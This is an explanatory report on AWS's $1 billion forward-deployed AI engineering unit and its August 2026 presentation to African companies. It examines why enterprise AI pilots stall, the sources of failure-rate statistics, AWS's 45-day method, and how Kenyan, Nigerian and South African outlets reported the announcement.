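# AWS's Forward-Deployed AI Engineers in Africa: The August 2026 Announcement

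## Why company AI trials stall and why suppliers began sending engineers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing, storage and software from its own data centres, so customers don't have to buy and run all the machines themselves. On 30 June 2026 Amazon announced that AWS would invest $1 billion in a unit of forward-deployed engineers. A technology supplier employs such engineers and sends them to work inside a customer's company, where they build a system with the customer's own staff. *$1bn AWS engineering firm to accelerate African AI* (Malinga, 2026), published by the South African technology site ITWeb, reports that an AWS executive presented the unit to African companies at the AWS Summit in Johannesburg in August.

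Companies commonly test much more AI than they put to use, and AWS offers the engineers as a remedy. A pilot, or proof of concept, is a small trial that the business does not yet rely on. A system is in production once people use it in everyday operations. Many of the newer projects involve AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions as well as answer questions. In allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM described such systems as able to carry out tasks and make decisions with limited human intervention.

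### From a demonstration to a working system

A small team can quickly build a chatbot or agent, but connecting it to company records and letting it do useful work is a far larger engineering job, as Goldstuck (2026) explained to South African readers in *Embedded AI engineers are here*. For example, an insurer might want an assistant to help its staff with claims. At a demonstration, the assistant could read a dozen sample forms and draft a sensible reply to each. But without a link to the insurer's records, it could not tell whether a customer's cover lapsed last month or whether someone had already paid the claim.

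The work starts with data. The insurer probably keeps policies, payments and past claims in separate systems, perhaps under different customer numbers, that somebody has to match. Borno (2026), an AWS vice president, advises companies in *Most AI investments fail* to begin with one use and connect only the data it needs. Borno's example is a telecoms operator that joins network measurements to service tickets and billing records to predict faults before customers notice them. Old records can also be unsuitable. Companies often collected them for compliance or logging, according to *AI Apocalypse*, a summary of a study by the American research institute RAND. One specialist RAND interviewed said, "80 percent of AI is the dirty work of data engineering."

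Next, the insurer must set permissions. A claims handler may read a medical report that a call-centre worker may not, so an assistant that serves both must apply each worker's access rules. The insurer must also decide which payments the assistant may approve alone and which need a person's signature.

The security team will then want to know, for instance, what happens if a claimant hides instructions to the software in the text of a claim. Borno recommends checking inputs for malicious content, comparing outputs with known facts and company policy, and watching for changes in behaviour after launch. One of her cases is a healthcare provider with 700,000 members. Its callers want medical advice or information about their cover, and a single invented answer could hurt someone.

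Links to older systems cause a good deal of the delay. Taimur Rashid runs the AWS Generative AI Innovation Center, which has helped customers build AI systems since 2023. In Computer Weekly's *Inside AWS's $1bn forward-deployed engineering initiative*, he said the current bottleneck is fitting agents into a company's existing workflows. Some of the databases involved have run for decades, and much of what the staff know about them isn't written down. IBM's *Why most enterprise AI projects stall before they scale* describes a case similar to the claims assistant, in which a bank's agent produced regulatory reports faster than any manual process. But a small team had to maintain the agent's data, people had to check each output, the reports needed further reconciliation before the bank could submit them, and the bank never extended the system.

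Testing has to cover much more than the dozen tidy forms, because real claims arrive with blurred photographs and missing pages, and thousands may come in after a storm. JustSolve's *Why South African AI investments are stalling* (2026), an article the South African technology company published itself, lists five causes of failure. The first is that teams build pilots for controlled conditions and never design them for real data and users.

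The insurer pays for computing each time the assistant reads a claim, so a bill that is easy to miss in a trial grows with use. Olivier (2026), in *The reason behind all those failed enterprise AI projects*, argued that usage bills make the growing number of failed pilots in South African organisations harder to ignore. Olivier heads the African business of Cloudera, a data software company, and has an interest in customers tidying their data first.

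AI trials also depend on staff using the tools. JustSolve cites IBM's 2026 survey of chief executives, in which 83% of the South African respondents said they were embedding AI across several workflows, while only 18% of their workforce used it regularly. Stanford researchers spent October 2019 to December 2023 alongside software developers at a multinational fashion company. In Stanford HAI's *Why corporate AI projects succeed or fail*, they traced disappointing projects to early interactions between developers and other employees.

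In RAND's interviews, misunderstandings about a project's purpose were the most common reason for failure, ahead of data and infrastructure. AWS argues that the bottleneck is now the engineering work of connecting models to a company's data and processes, as the Nigerian trade publication Marketing Edge reported. But AWS's own chief executive, Matt Garman, has made a point similar to RAND's. In Converge Digest's *Cisco AI Summit AWS Matt Garman on infrastructure network and silicon priorities*, he named the lack of clear success measures at the start as the most common gap, because without them a company cannot decide which pilots deserve wider use. An engineer who sits among the claims handlers may well catch a misunderstanding that a remote contractor would miss, but the insurer's managers still have to decide what they want the assistant to achieve.

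### What the figures on stalled pilots count

Estimates of how many pilots reach production vary widely, partly because they count different things.

The most favourable figure is also the oldest. In August 2022, before ChatGPT and the rush into generative AI, the market research firm Gartner (2022) reported from a survey of executives that an average of 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production. For generative AI alone, Borno quotes a later Gartner report that companies abandoned 60% of proofs of concept on completion in 2024, though the other 40% did not necessarily all reach production. The lowest figure of this kind comes from The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), which draws on the consultancy Deloitte's poll of more than 3,000 executives. Such polls record what managers report about their companies, so the 25% could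 be a share of pilots, as the headline has it, or a share of companies. The three figures do not establish a decline because the respondents and the projects differ.

Another much-quoted number, 95%, measures effect on profit. Velotta's *Forward Deployed Engineers Are a Sign That Enterprise AI Has Hit the Hard Part* attributes it to a study of 300 public AI deployments by the NANDA initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which found that 95% had no measurable effect on profit and loss. A claims assistant could be live and popular with staff and still fall into that 95%. According to Scott's *Be the 5%*, two Amazon managers ran a session at a customer-service conference in Las Vegas whose central argument was that 95% of company pilots never reach production, which turned MIT's finding about profit into one about deployment.

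The figure in the August 2026 coverage may have a similar origin. Marketing Edge wrote, without naming a source, that "up to 80 per cent" of company AI projects stall at an early stage, apparently the proof of concept. Malinga's report from the same summit does not include the figure.

In South Africa, JustSolve had already written in June that 80% of AI projects fail to deliver their intended business value, linking to a consultancy's compilation of research from RAND, MIT, McKinsey and Gartner. JustSolve took this to mean that fewer than four of every thirty or so projects reach production. That does not follow, because an 80% failure rate would leave six successes in thirty, and a project can reach production and still fail to deliver the intended value.

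Of the institutions in that compilation, RAND has the closest wording. Its report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* contains the sentence "By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail". The researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects go wrong but did not count failures themselves. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* accordingly attributes the 80% to research that RAND cited.

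Similar numbers go back further. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, mentioned recent surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate between 83% and 92%. In 2018 Gartner predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams in charge. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* describes how numerous articles turned this forecast about wrong answers into a statement that 85% of AI projects fail.

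No document connects any of these to the sentence in Marketing Edge, so the origin of the August figure remains unknown. RAND's second-hand estimate is the most likely source. No source in this chain found by measurement that 80% of projects stall at the pilot stage, and the surveys that covered that stage reported different results.

### AWS's record before 2026

For comparison, Kell (2025), in *Amazon's AWS launched a gen AI innovation lab for customers*, reported AWS's statement that, by its own measurement, more than 65% of the projects its Innovation Center worked on in 2025 had gone into production. Sri Elaprolu, then the centre's director, defined production as a solution that is live and brings business results, which is a stricter test than being switched on. AWS did not say how it counted projects that were still under way in December, or how many ideas it turned away before they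 became projects.

The second omission matters because the centre filters projects early. Each project opens with a workshop of several hours for the customer's business leaders, technologists and the people in charge of its data, who in some companies had never met to discuss the idea. The team then examines the data and agrees on the expected return and a date for it. A customer that completes these steps is a better prospect than the average company with a pilot. Cox Automotive, an American car-industry software company and one of the centre's clients, considered more than 57 ideas for agents and has put 20 into full production, roughly a third. That ratio shows how much the result depends on where the count starts, though it does not contradict the 65%, because ideas are not pilots. The choice of comparison also matters, because AWS's rate is about forty points above the Deloitte figure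 but only eleven above Gartner's from 2022.

The centre succeeded an older team. Rashid dates the approach to 2017, when AWS set up a Machine Learning Solutions Lab and sent scientists to work with customers on problems such as product recommendations and fraud detection. In June 2023 AWS relaunched it as the Generative AI Innovation Center with $100 million and added business strategists. Accounts differ on how much more money AWS added in 2025. Kell writes that it doubled its investment, while Rashid writes that it added another $120 million. By the end of that year the centre had worked with well over 1,000 customers. Projects that took six to eight weeks (42 to 56 days) in the beginning could now take as little as 45 days, which is still within the original range.

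According to Rashid, the centre built many prototypes, and customers then asked for training and for help putting the prototypes into production. A strategist and a scientist were no longer enough. "Now you also need an engineer," he told Computer Weekly. The $1 billion unit grew out of that need.

### Palantir's model and the rush of 2026

The job title "forward-deployed engineer" is older than generative AI. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, coined it more than a decade ago, according to Constantin (2026), in *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers*. Palantir placed technical experts inside its customers' organisations to build complex software and get people using it. This also helped Palantir, because the engineers saw what customers struggled with and told the people who planned the product, according to the research firm Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are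 The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*. Goldstuck says a consultant typically studies a problem and recommends a course of action, whereas a forward-deployed engineer joins the customer's team and builds the system.

AI suppliers send engineers partly for commercial reasons. A stalled pilot brings in little revenue, and Goldstuck points out that a live system on AWS will probably keep using AWS computing, storage and AI services. Peter Bryant of the research firm Omdia told Computer Weekly that suppliers were making these investments because their existing way of selling had not done enough to give customers clear value.

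A large company can also use its own engineers. Earlier in 2026, Uber sent 30 of its engineers to sit with its finance, legal and human resources staff for two weeks at a time. According to Forrester, a financial report that had taken two days to produce then took ten minutes. Forrester expects companies to employ such teams permanently eventually, but believes almost none can staff them today.

Four suppliers announced programmes within about two months, between May and July 2026. The details below for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft come from Forrester.

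Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first. On 4 May it announced a $1.5 billion services venture with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The venture formally opened on 15 July as Ode with Anthropic. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced the Deployment Company, with an initial investment of $4 billion. OpenAI has majority ownership and control, and the 19 other backers include the consultancies McKinsey and Capgemini. AWS announced its $1 billion on 30 June, and two days later Microsoft presented its Frontier Company, with $2.5 billion and 6,000 people. Marketing Edge describes all 6,000 as forward-deployed engineers, while Forrester describes them more broadly.

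The four sums total $9 billion. Outside investors back the Anthropic and OpenAI ventures, while AWS, as Constantin notes, is paying for its unit entirely from its own funds.

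## June 2026: AWS creates its forward-deployed engineering unit

The new unit is called AWS Forward Deployed Engineering, or AWS FDE. Francessca Vasquez, the AWS vice president in charge of it, told the trade publication Channel Dive that it was a separate business unit within AWS, not a standalone company. AWS is moving the Generative AI Innovation Center's staff into the unit. Vasquez told the broadcaster CNBC, in remarks quoted by the business news site Quartz, that people with these skills had worked at AWS for years, but that the company had never put them all in one unit with a common way of working.

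Amazon announced the unit on 30 June at an AWS event in Washington. It promised that AI agents would do much of the building, that a deployment would take days instead of months, and that customers could run the system themselves once the engineers left. AWS wants customers that have finished experimenting with AI, especially financial firms, other regulated businesses and governments.

The unit also takes on larger jobs than a typical pilot. Vasquez said the work covers a whole business workflow, according to *AWS launches forward-deployed engineering team to speed enterprise agentic AI adoption* (Dotson, 2026), published on launch day. For the insurer with the claims assistant, that could mean everything from the first phone call about a burst pipe to the payment, while a pilot might only draft replies to forms.

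### What the $1 billion covers and what customers pay

The $1 billion covers market development funds, cash and credits, and allocations for partners (independent firms that sell, build or run systems on AWS) as well as engineers, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Suppliers commonly use market development funds to help other firms promote their products, and cloud credits reduce a customer's bill. Some of the investment is therefore sales support, and some may be spent on AWS's own services. The announcement included no breakdown or timetable. *Amazon's AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers* (Bensinger, Reuters, 2026) calls the sum "initial".

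AWS charges a fixed price tied to an outcome instead of billing by the hour. When an hourly project runs late, the customer pays for the extra weeks, whereas under a fixed price the supplier normally bears that cost. The supplier's risk therefore depends on which outcome the contract names. AWS could more easily put a claims assistant into service than get an insurer to settle simple claims within a day. Neither Amazon nor Constellation Research gave a price or an example of an agreed outcome.

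Vasquez told Bensinger that AWS would judge the unit by how quickly customers develop a new product or learn new skills. By that standard, a system delivered early would count as a success even if it saved the insurer no money and fell into MIT's 95%.

### Pods and the 45-day stay

AWS calls its team at one customer a pod, but the first reports disagreed about what the term meant. Bensinger wrote that AWS aimed to send "five to six pods of engineers" to customers for 45-day periods, while Quartz described one pod of about five or six engineers at each client.

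Quartz's version is almost certainly right. Channel Dive, which interviewed Vasquez, also reported pods of five to six engineers, with each pod working with the AI agents it builds. Five or six pods would put 25 to 36 people inside one customer, which is a lot for a unit that Constellation Research reported was starting with only hundreds of engineers. The job site AbilityLinks carried an advertisement, apparently from AWS, for a manager to lead "a pod" and 5 to 15 engineers, with one or more customers at a time. A second advertisement there was for a senior manager to lead several pods and 15 to 30 or more engineers.

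Amazon says many of these engineers also build AWS's own AI services. Rashid told Computer Weekly that the teams would combine science, engineering, strategy and security. The teams don't always move into the customer's offices. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, set up a technology hub in Seattle, AWS's home city, where it works with a team from the centre. The bank chooses possible uses for AI and flies in suitable groups of employees for three-week sprints. The employees then go home and put the results into production.

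The 45 days come from a method AWS calls AI 45, which allows 45 minutes to reach an idea, 45 hours to build a prototype and 45 days for the engagement. AWS adjusts the length of the engagement to suit the case. Its executives have since made slightly different promises about the timing. *AWS’ $1B FDE Push* (Haranas, 2026), an article in the trade magazine CRN, reports that Ruba Borno spoke in October of customers getting value in 45 days, under the slogan "Live in 45". In November Julia Chen, an AWS vice president who works with partners, expected projects to reach production in 45 to 90 days. The upper end of that range is three months, which doesn't fit the June promise of days instead of months.

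Chen's estimate may also exclude the time customers spend on earlier decisions. *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production* (Haranas, 2026) included the estimate and a comment from Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology, a large American partner of AWS. Bushman thought the schedule was possible because customers who reach this stage have already decided where the system will run and which model it will use. An insurer still debating those choices would need longer.

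AWS told Reuters that the unit would have "thousands" of employees, some hired from outside and some from other Amazon teams, but gave no exact number. As an illustration, 1,000 engineers working in pods of five or six would form between 166 and 200 pods. If each pod completed eight 45-day stays a year, the pods could handle roughly 1,300 to 1,600 engagements annually.

That is an upper limit, because eight stays fill 360 days and leave almost no time for holidays or preparation. If AWS means 45 working days, a pod could complete at most five stays a year, and the total drops to between 830 and 1,000. If each project takes 90 calendar days, the total is about 660 to 800. The number of customers would be lower still, since some would take a second project.

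### AI agents build and people check

Within a pod, AI agents do much of the development work, using a method AWS calls the AI-Driven Development Lifecycle. For every task, the AI draws up a plan, asks about anything unclear, and carries out the plan only after people approve it, according to AWS's *AI-Driven Development Life Cycle*.

A project has three phases. In Inception, the AI turns a business aim into detailed requirements and divides the work into units. If the aim is to settle simple claims faster, its questions might include which claims count as simple or how large a payment the assistant may approve alone. The whole team answers together in a session AWS calls Mob Elaboration. In Construction, the AI proposes the system's structure, code and tests, while the team makes the technical decisions. In Operations, the AI manages the computing set-up and the release of new versions under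 the team's supervision.

The work cycles, which AWS calls bolts, last hours or days instead of the weeks of a usual programming sprint. The AI saves its plans, requirements and designs in the project's code repository so it can use them in later sessions.

This takes up a good deal of the customer's time, because AWS wants the relevant people to meet and review the AI's plan at every stage. At the insurer, a claims manager and a security specialist would have to be free several times a week, perhaps several times a day. If they are busy, the agents have to wait or the team has to approve plans that nobody with the right knowledge has read.

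AWS reports productivity gains of 4.5 times, and in some cases more than 10 times, for small groups of experienced people who work with AI agents. It calls these groups frontier teams, and Amazon uses the same name for the teams it sends to customers. But faster development shortens only part of a project. Suppose half of a 90-day job is development and the other half is getting access to data, settling permissions and testing with staff. A gain of 4.5 times would cut development from 45 days to 10, and the whole job would still take 55 days.

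### The knowledge graph in the customer's account

An agent can't settle a claim correctly without information about which records belong together. To help with this, AWS's engineers install a semantic layer in the customer's AWS account. This software connects to the company's data sources, adds descriptions of what they hold, and uses AI to produce a knowledge graph, which stores the company's information and the relations within it in a form other software can query. The insurer's graph might link a woman to her policy, the policy to a payment she missed in March, and both to the claim she filed in April, even if three systems each give her a different customer number.

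Brian Mitchell, a product director at AWS, told Constellation Research that the company intended to install this kind of shared context in almost all its engagements. In June, AWS also previewed a related product, AWS Context. In *AWS and the End of the Naive Agent*, Shimmin (2026) compares it with the common practice of searching a company's documents for passages that resemble the question and passing those to the model. Shimmin, an analyst at Futurum, a research firm that also works for technology companies, considers this practice adequate for summarising documents, but argues that agents working across several databases need more because they otherwise invent links between data sets.

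AWS Context infers many of the real links, but people have to settle disagreements. Shimmin's example is "net revenue", which sales and accounting departments define differently. A companion tool, the Context Ontology Accelerator, finds such conflicts and sends them to the company's own experts to resolve before agents rely on the result. (An ontology is a formal set of definitions and relations.) An insurer might discover that one system dates a claim from the accident and another from the day the form arrived, which matters if the customer's cover lapsed in between.

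Amazon's internal teams used the same design in Amazon Quick, an AI assistant. Amazon reported that the design raised their retrieval accuracy by 29 points and made their use of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, ten times more efficient. A company with forty years of badly labelled records may see a smaller gain.

By 3 December AWS had made Context generally available. Customers can create and store a graph for supported AWS data services free of charge, according to Lagonsin's *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data* (2026). The feature that lets experts add their knowledge through ontologies was still in preview, according to AWS's Chinese-language press release, *Amazon Context正式可用，并支持免费创建上下文图谱* (2026). Customers can export the graph's contents in Apache Iceberg, an open format that other companies' software can read. Agents access the graph through the Model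 Context Protocol, an open standard, so they can run on models from Anthropic or OpenAI as well as on AWS's own agent service.

For security, Amazon lists hardware-based isolation, which uses the design of the machines to keep each customer's work separate; end-to-end encryption, which makes intercepted data unreadable to outsiders; and a promise that customer data never leaves the customer's governance framework. A governance framework is a set of rules about who may do what with data, so the promise does not determine which country the data will be stored in.

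Isolation and encryption do not enforce the insurer's own rules about which employee may see which record. Shimmin writes that AWS Context checks an agent's identity and keeps the agent within its permissions. Shimmin advises companies to demand such control down to individual database rows.

### What the engineers leave behind

Amazon describes the customer's engineers as moving from observers of the pod's work to co-builders and then to operators who run the system themselves. If the three stages were equal, each would last 15 days of a 45-day stay, which is not long for engineers who may also have their usual jobs to do.

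When the pod leaves, the customer keeps the working system, the knowledge graph, documents describing the system's structure, and runbooks (step-by-step instructions for operating and repairing it). Some of the customer's employees will also have had training so they can help their colleagues. Amazon reasons that knowledge held in the customer's code will remain when people change jobs, unlike the unwritten knowledge that makes decades-old databases so hard to connect.

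Rashid told Computer Weekly that customers must also learn the development method, because adopting AI changes how a team operates. A company that has learned the method could build its next agent with its own staff.

AWS nevertheless hopes to be involved in that next project. Mitchell said each customer would have an exit strategy, but Constellation Research also reported that AWS expected its engineers to stay on for further uses. The two plans are compatible if, for example, the insurer runs its claims assistant alone and brings in a pod for fraud detection. In August, African commentators discussed whether the handover prevents dependence.

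### Partners train their own teams

AWS planned from the start to involve its partners, partly because most customers already work with one. Vasquez expected customers to want pods that mixed AWS engineers with partner staff, and said AWS would spend part of the $1 billion training partners in its methods. Caylent, Slalom and Quantiphi, which had worked with the Innovation Center, had already joined. Vasquez could imagine partners leading projects themselves, but told Channel Dive, "I don't think we're fully there yet."

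AWS later launched a partner-led version. Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners* explains that consulting firms form dedicated teams of engineers with AWS credentials to deliver the systems. In a CRN interview, *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead*, Rashid described joint delivery, in which AWS would supply software engineers and scientists, while partners would bring existing customer relationships, industry knowledge and the staff to operate systems widely.

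Partners also add capacity. In October Borno told Haranas that demand for this work exceeded what AWS and its partners could supply. Intuitive.AI, a partner in New Jersey, had deployed about 42 engineers in one month, enough for seven or eight pods, on projects for very large American companies.

In the same month, AWS introduced credentials for its partners' engineers in three subjects: Ground, which covers a company's data and definitions; Orchestrate, which covers agents and their tools, including how they recover from errors; and Prove, which covers testing, security and human control. Each subject has two levels. Candidates must complete practical tasks in an environment that AWS provides, so attending a course or passing a multiple-choice exam is not enough.

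At re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas, AWS added a qualification for whole firms, the FDE Competency. To apply, a firm must be an Advanced or Premier tier partner and already hold AWS's competencies in AI and data. It must also have a dedicated team with AWS credentials, a record of completed work for AWS customers and a repeatable delivery process.

These tests partly address a complaint that Ray Wang, head of Constellation Research, made in June. He said that many people with the new job title were really sales staff, and that a true forward-deployed engineer builds the product while solving the customer's problem. Chen acknowledged in November that there was "a big question" about what such an engineer is. Customers can now check whether a firm has met AWS's definition, although AWS wrote that definition and profits when its partners win work.

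AWS also expects each partner-led project to produce a reusable "harness" that the partner owns permanently. Chen said it includes industry definitions, methods for testing agents, connectors to other software, tools for running agents, and context graphs. A partner that had built a claims system for one insurer could begin the next insurer's system with much of this ready. The two insurers may well compete, so the first would want its contract to say which definitions and graphs are general to the industry and which belong only to that insurer.

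AWS is also changing how it pays partners. *AWS' 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS is introducing a tool that measures how much AWS revenue each partner brings in, and that in 2027 it will begin switching its incentive programmes, one by one, to payments based on that measure. If this applies to forward-deployed work, a partner could earn more from AWS when a customer's computing bill rises, even if the customer has agreed a fixed price for the project.

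By December, AWS FDE also had a team for physical AI, which covers robots and other machines that sense and act in the world. In an interview with SiliconANGLE, a paid media partner of the conference, the team's leader, Alla Simoneau, described 45-day projects alongside customers' own scientists and engineers (Stevens, 2026, *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI*). A small model on the machine makes the immediate decisions, and the machine sends unusual cases to the cloud, where engineers use them to retrain the model.

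## August 2026: the announcement in Johannesburg and its reporting in Kenya and Nigeria

AWS presented the unit to African companies at the AWS Summit Johannesburg on 19 August, seven weeks after the launch in Washington. The summit was a free one-day event at the Gallagher Convention Centre, with more than 80 sessions and a 90-minute keynote. AWS (2026) listed keynote speakers including Jyoti Ball, who runs AWS's business in sub-Saharan Africa, technology executives from the South African banks Standard Bank and FirstRand, and Jonathan Allen, an AWS executive in residence. AWS's advance description of the keynote covered AI agents, software modernisation and security but did not mention AWS FDE.

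The unit was also absent from the agenda of AWS's *Partner Summit Johannesburg*, held for regional partners at the same venue the day before. The sessions covered partner programmes, using agents to migrate old code, and the groundwork for AI applications. Speakers may still have discussed the unit, since AWS had promised in June that partners would have an important role.

The South African trade site IT-Online published the first report from the summit, Gibson (2026), *AI and cloud set to transform Africa*, at 11:33 on 19 August, three minutes after the keynote was scheduled to end. It was about Ball's message that there had never been a more exciting time to be a developer, particularly in Africa, not forward-deployed engineering. Allen discussed forward-deployed engineering at a media roundtable the same day, and the articles about it came out over the next twelve days.

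IT-Online again published first, on 20 August. Its article, *AWS invests $1bn to embed AI-forward engineers* (Davison, 2026), quotes Allen at length, but almost every word comes from the June announcement. Amazon had written that its teams install a semantic layer in the customer's account and that "it connects to enterprise data sources". IT-Online's version omits the semantic layer, so "it" refers to nothing. Allen may have spoken from the June text, or AWS may have supplied a copy with his name on it. The article contains nothing specific to Africa. Channelwise, another South African trade site, carried the same text, so it offers no independent account of what Allen said.

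Two reports followed on 21 August. Malinga's report on ITWeb is the main record of Allen's remarks about African companies. Capital FM's report has a Nairobi dateline, and the headline of the allAfrica version begins with "Kenya", but the article describes no Kenyan programme, customer or office and doesn't mention Allen or the summit.

Njaaga (2026), *New AI push seeks to cut deployment time from months to days*, covered the story for the Kenyan newspaper The Standard on 22 August and did not report a Kenyan programme either. The two Kenyan articles present much the same facts in a similar order. They also share wording that Amazon's June announcement lacks, such as a contrast between knowledge held in software and knowledge held by "individual employees or external consultants". Both refer to thousands of AI "specialists", as Goldstuck did in South Africa on 25 August, while Amazon's announcement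 uses only "engineers" and "experts". The writers may have used a common press release, or The Standard may have worked from Capital FM's article.

Neither Kenyan article gives the June launch date, which Malinga and Marketing Edge both include, so readers in Kenya could easily have thought the investment was new that week. The article in Marketing Edge, a Nigerian publication, is undated but was online by 31 August. It has the most new material of these reports, including a quotation from the roundtable, an explanation of how a project proceeds, and AWS's admission that it had no African case studies ready to share.

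### What Allen said about African companies

Malinga quoted Allen as saying only that the model "could become increasingly relevant" to African enterprises as they move from proofs of concept to systems with measurable results. Malinga's report opens with a firmer claim, attributed to AWS, that the unit will help organisations across Africa make that change. Malinga noted that Allen discussed the approach only briefly.

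AWS's argument for Africa depends mainly on what the engineers pass on to customers. The company told ITWeb that faster deployment was only part of the attraction for African organisations. It said the unit could leave them with engineering skills, rules for governing AI and knowledge of how to run the system, helping them reach production "without creating long-term dependence on external technology specialists".

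Little of that reasoning is particular to Africa, since companies elsewhere would also prefer not to depend on outsiders. Marketing Edge made the regional case more clearly, writing that African interest in generative and agentic AI was outpacing the specialised talent, infrastructure and budget needed to deploy it. A supplier that trains a company's existing staff has more to offer where experienced AI engineers are hard to hire.

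But the same shortage makes the handover harder. An insurer whose two programmers spend all their time keeping its payment system working may have nobody to spare for 45 days of work with the pod. It could end up with a good claims agent that none of its staff can repair.

Marketing Edge reported that AWS acknowledged it was too early to share Africa-specific case studies publicly. That could mean that projects were still confidential or unfinished, or that none had begun.

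### From a 45-minute meeting to a 45-day project

At the roundtable, Allen said that AWS always begins with "45 minutes with a customer ideating on what they want to do" and then spends 45 days "getting into production". According to Marketing Edge, 45 hours between these two stages go into checking the customer's data, infrastructure and security controls, and whether the idea makes economic sense.

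Other descriptions of the 45 hours differ slightly. The website Business Tech Navigator, which had published the sequence by 11 July, wrote that the team validates the concept with data and tooling. AWS's AI 45 method allows the same time for building a prototype. The two descriptions are compatible, because running a rough prototype on real records quickly shows whether the records are good enough.

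AWS has not specified whether it means elapsed hours or working hours. In elapsed time, the whole sequence takes just under 47 days. If AWS means eight-hour working days, the 45 hours take more than a working week and the whole sequence takes a little over ten weeks. Both totals assume that each stage immediately follows the previous one, with no pause to agree a contract or obtain access to data.

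The insurer from the earlier examples can show what happens at each stage and what might stop the project. The figures here are invented.

The group spends 45 minutes choosing the problem. The head of claims arrives wanting "AI in claims", which is too vague to build. By the end of the meeting, the group should have something much narrower. For example, an agent could handle burst-pipe claims below $500 by checking that the customer was insured, asking for any missing papers and preparing a payment for a clerk to approve. The group also needs a measure of success, such as cutting the average wait from twelve days to three.

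The idea could fail at this point if the head of claims wants faster payments, the finance director wants fewer wrongful payments, and nobody present has the authority to choose. It might also fail if a clerk explains that most of the delay happens because the claim form doesn't ask for the plumber's invoice, since the insurer can improve the form without AWS.

In the 45-hour stage, the engineers test the idea by comparing the agent's decisions on 200 old burst-pipe claims with those the clerks made. If they could not match 50 of the claims to a policy because the insurer's systems use different customer numbers, the agent would be useless for a quarter of the work until somebody corrected the records.

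The infrastructure may cause trouble too. If the old policy system releases its data only once a night, a customer who pays an overdue premium in the morning will still appear uninsured that afternoon. Security could stop the project if the insurer cannot give software its own restricted access. Lending the agent a manager's login would be quick, but it would also give the agent access to every medical report on file.

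Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 of these claims a month and the agent saves $2 of a clerk's time on each, or $4,000 a month. The AI model costs 50 cents a claim, or $1,000 a month, and maintenance costs another $1,500. That leaves $1,500 a month, so a $90,000 project would take five years to pay for itself. An insurer with 20,000 such claims a month and the same maintenance bill would recover the money in a little over three months. The small insurer should probably stop here, after about a week's work.

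The pod and the insurer's staff now have 45 days to build the full agent, connect it to the live systems, test it and put it into production. A careful insurer might have the agent process real claims for two weeks while clerks still made all the decisions, which would leave 31 days for everything else. If the company that maintains the policy system needs six weeks to open a connection, that takes up 42 of the 45 days. A security committee that meets once a month could cause a similar delay. The tests may also go badly, for example if the agent keeps recommending payment on policies that lapsed before the pipe burst.

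When time runs short, managers tend to reduce the scope. On day 45 the agent might handle claims from a single branch, with a clerk rechecking every file from the beginning. Under a fixed-price contract, the insurer and AWS would need to agree beforehand whether that counts as production. The definition AWS used for its Innovation Center would require the agent to be live and producing business results, so it would at least need to shorten the wait.

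The 45-day count starts only once an idea has passed AWS's tests, so it excludes ideas that fail and any months a company spends repairing its records before trying again. This could matter a good deal in Africa. AWS tests for infrastructure and money, among other things, and Marketing Edge describes both as scarce there, so some of the companies that most need outside engineers may never start the 45 days.

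### "A few days", "weeks" or 45 days

The August articles give several estimates of how long a deployment takes. Amazon's phrase in June was "from months to days", with no specific number. Allen repeated it in Johannesburg, and both Kenyan outlets reported it. Malinga wrote that the engineers would develop and deploy systems "within a few days". This is probably a loose paraphrase, because the same article quotes Allen's "months to days", and neither his remarks nor Amazon's announcement includes a promise of "a few days".

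The 45 days Allen gave at the roundtable technically fit the June wording, but most people would call that a month and a half. An insurer that had read only ITWeb might release its claims experts for three or four days, but the project needs them on and off for at least six weeks.

In the best-known customer example, Gary Brantley, chief information officer of the US National Football League (NFL), said in Amazon's June announcement that the league had launched new products with AWS FDE "in just weeks". He did not say how many weeks or when the count began, so his statement is consistent with Allen's longer estimate of 45 days, or about six and a half weeks.

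The 45-day figure is also older than the unit. The previous December, Kell's article in Fortune (2025) gave it as the shortest time in which the Innovation Center could deploy a project. Eight months later, Allen gave it as the time AWS normally spends. Even the centre's first projects could take as little as six weeks, so the "months" in the slogan make more sense as a description of how long companies take without such help, but Amazon did not identify the projects it was comparing.

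In *AWS puts $2.3bn behind Africa's cloud, AI future*, Malinga (2026) reported that Ball told the summit an East African insurance company had used an AI agent and Amazon technology to take a product from concept to production in 20 days, less than half the time Allen gave. Ball did not name the insurer, and Malinga does not describe the product or link the project to AWS FDE. If the insurer's own staff did the work, the case would suggest that some African companies can move quickly without a pod.

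A simple agent that answers questions about opening hours could reasonably go live in a week, while one that pays claims could take much longer than 45 days. As Goldstuck pointed out, whether AWS can keep its promise of speed depends heavily on the state of the customer's data and systems and the complexity of the job.

### No African share of the $1 billion

Most of the August coverage repeated what Amazon had published in June. Allen's three principles (AI agents, speed and self-sufficiency) and the named customers are the same as in the original announcement. Amazon had credited several older projects, including one for the carmaker BMW, to the Innovation Center, but Malinga's ITWeb article listed them straight after the new unit's customers without mentioning the centre. A reader could easily have taken them for the new unit's work.

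The sequence of 45 minutes, 45 hours and 45 days does not appear in the June announcement, but it was already public in July. The main addition in August was the argument about African companies. In June, Amazon had written of "customers worldwide" without mentioning Africa.

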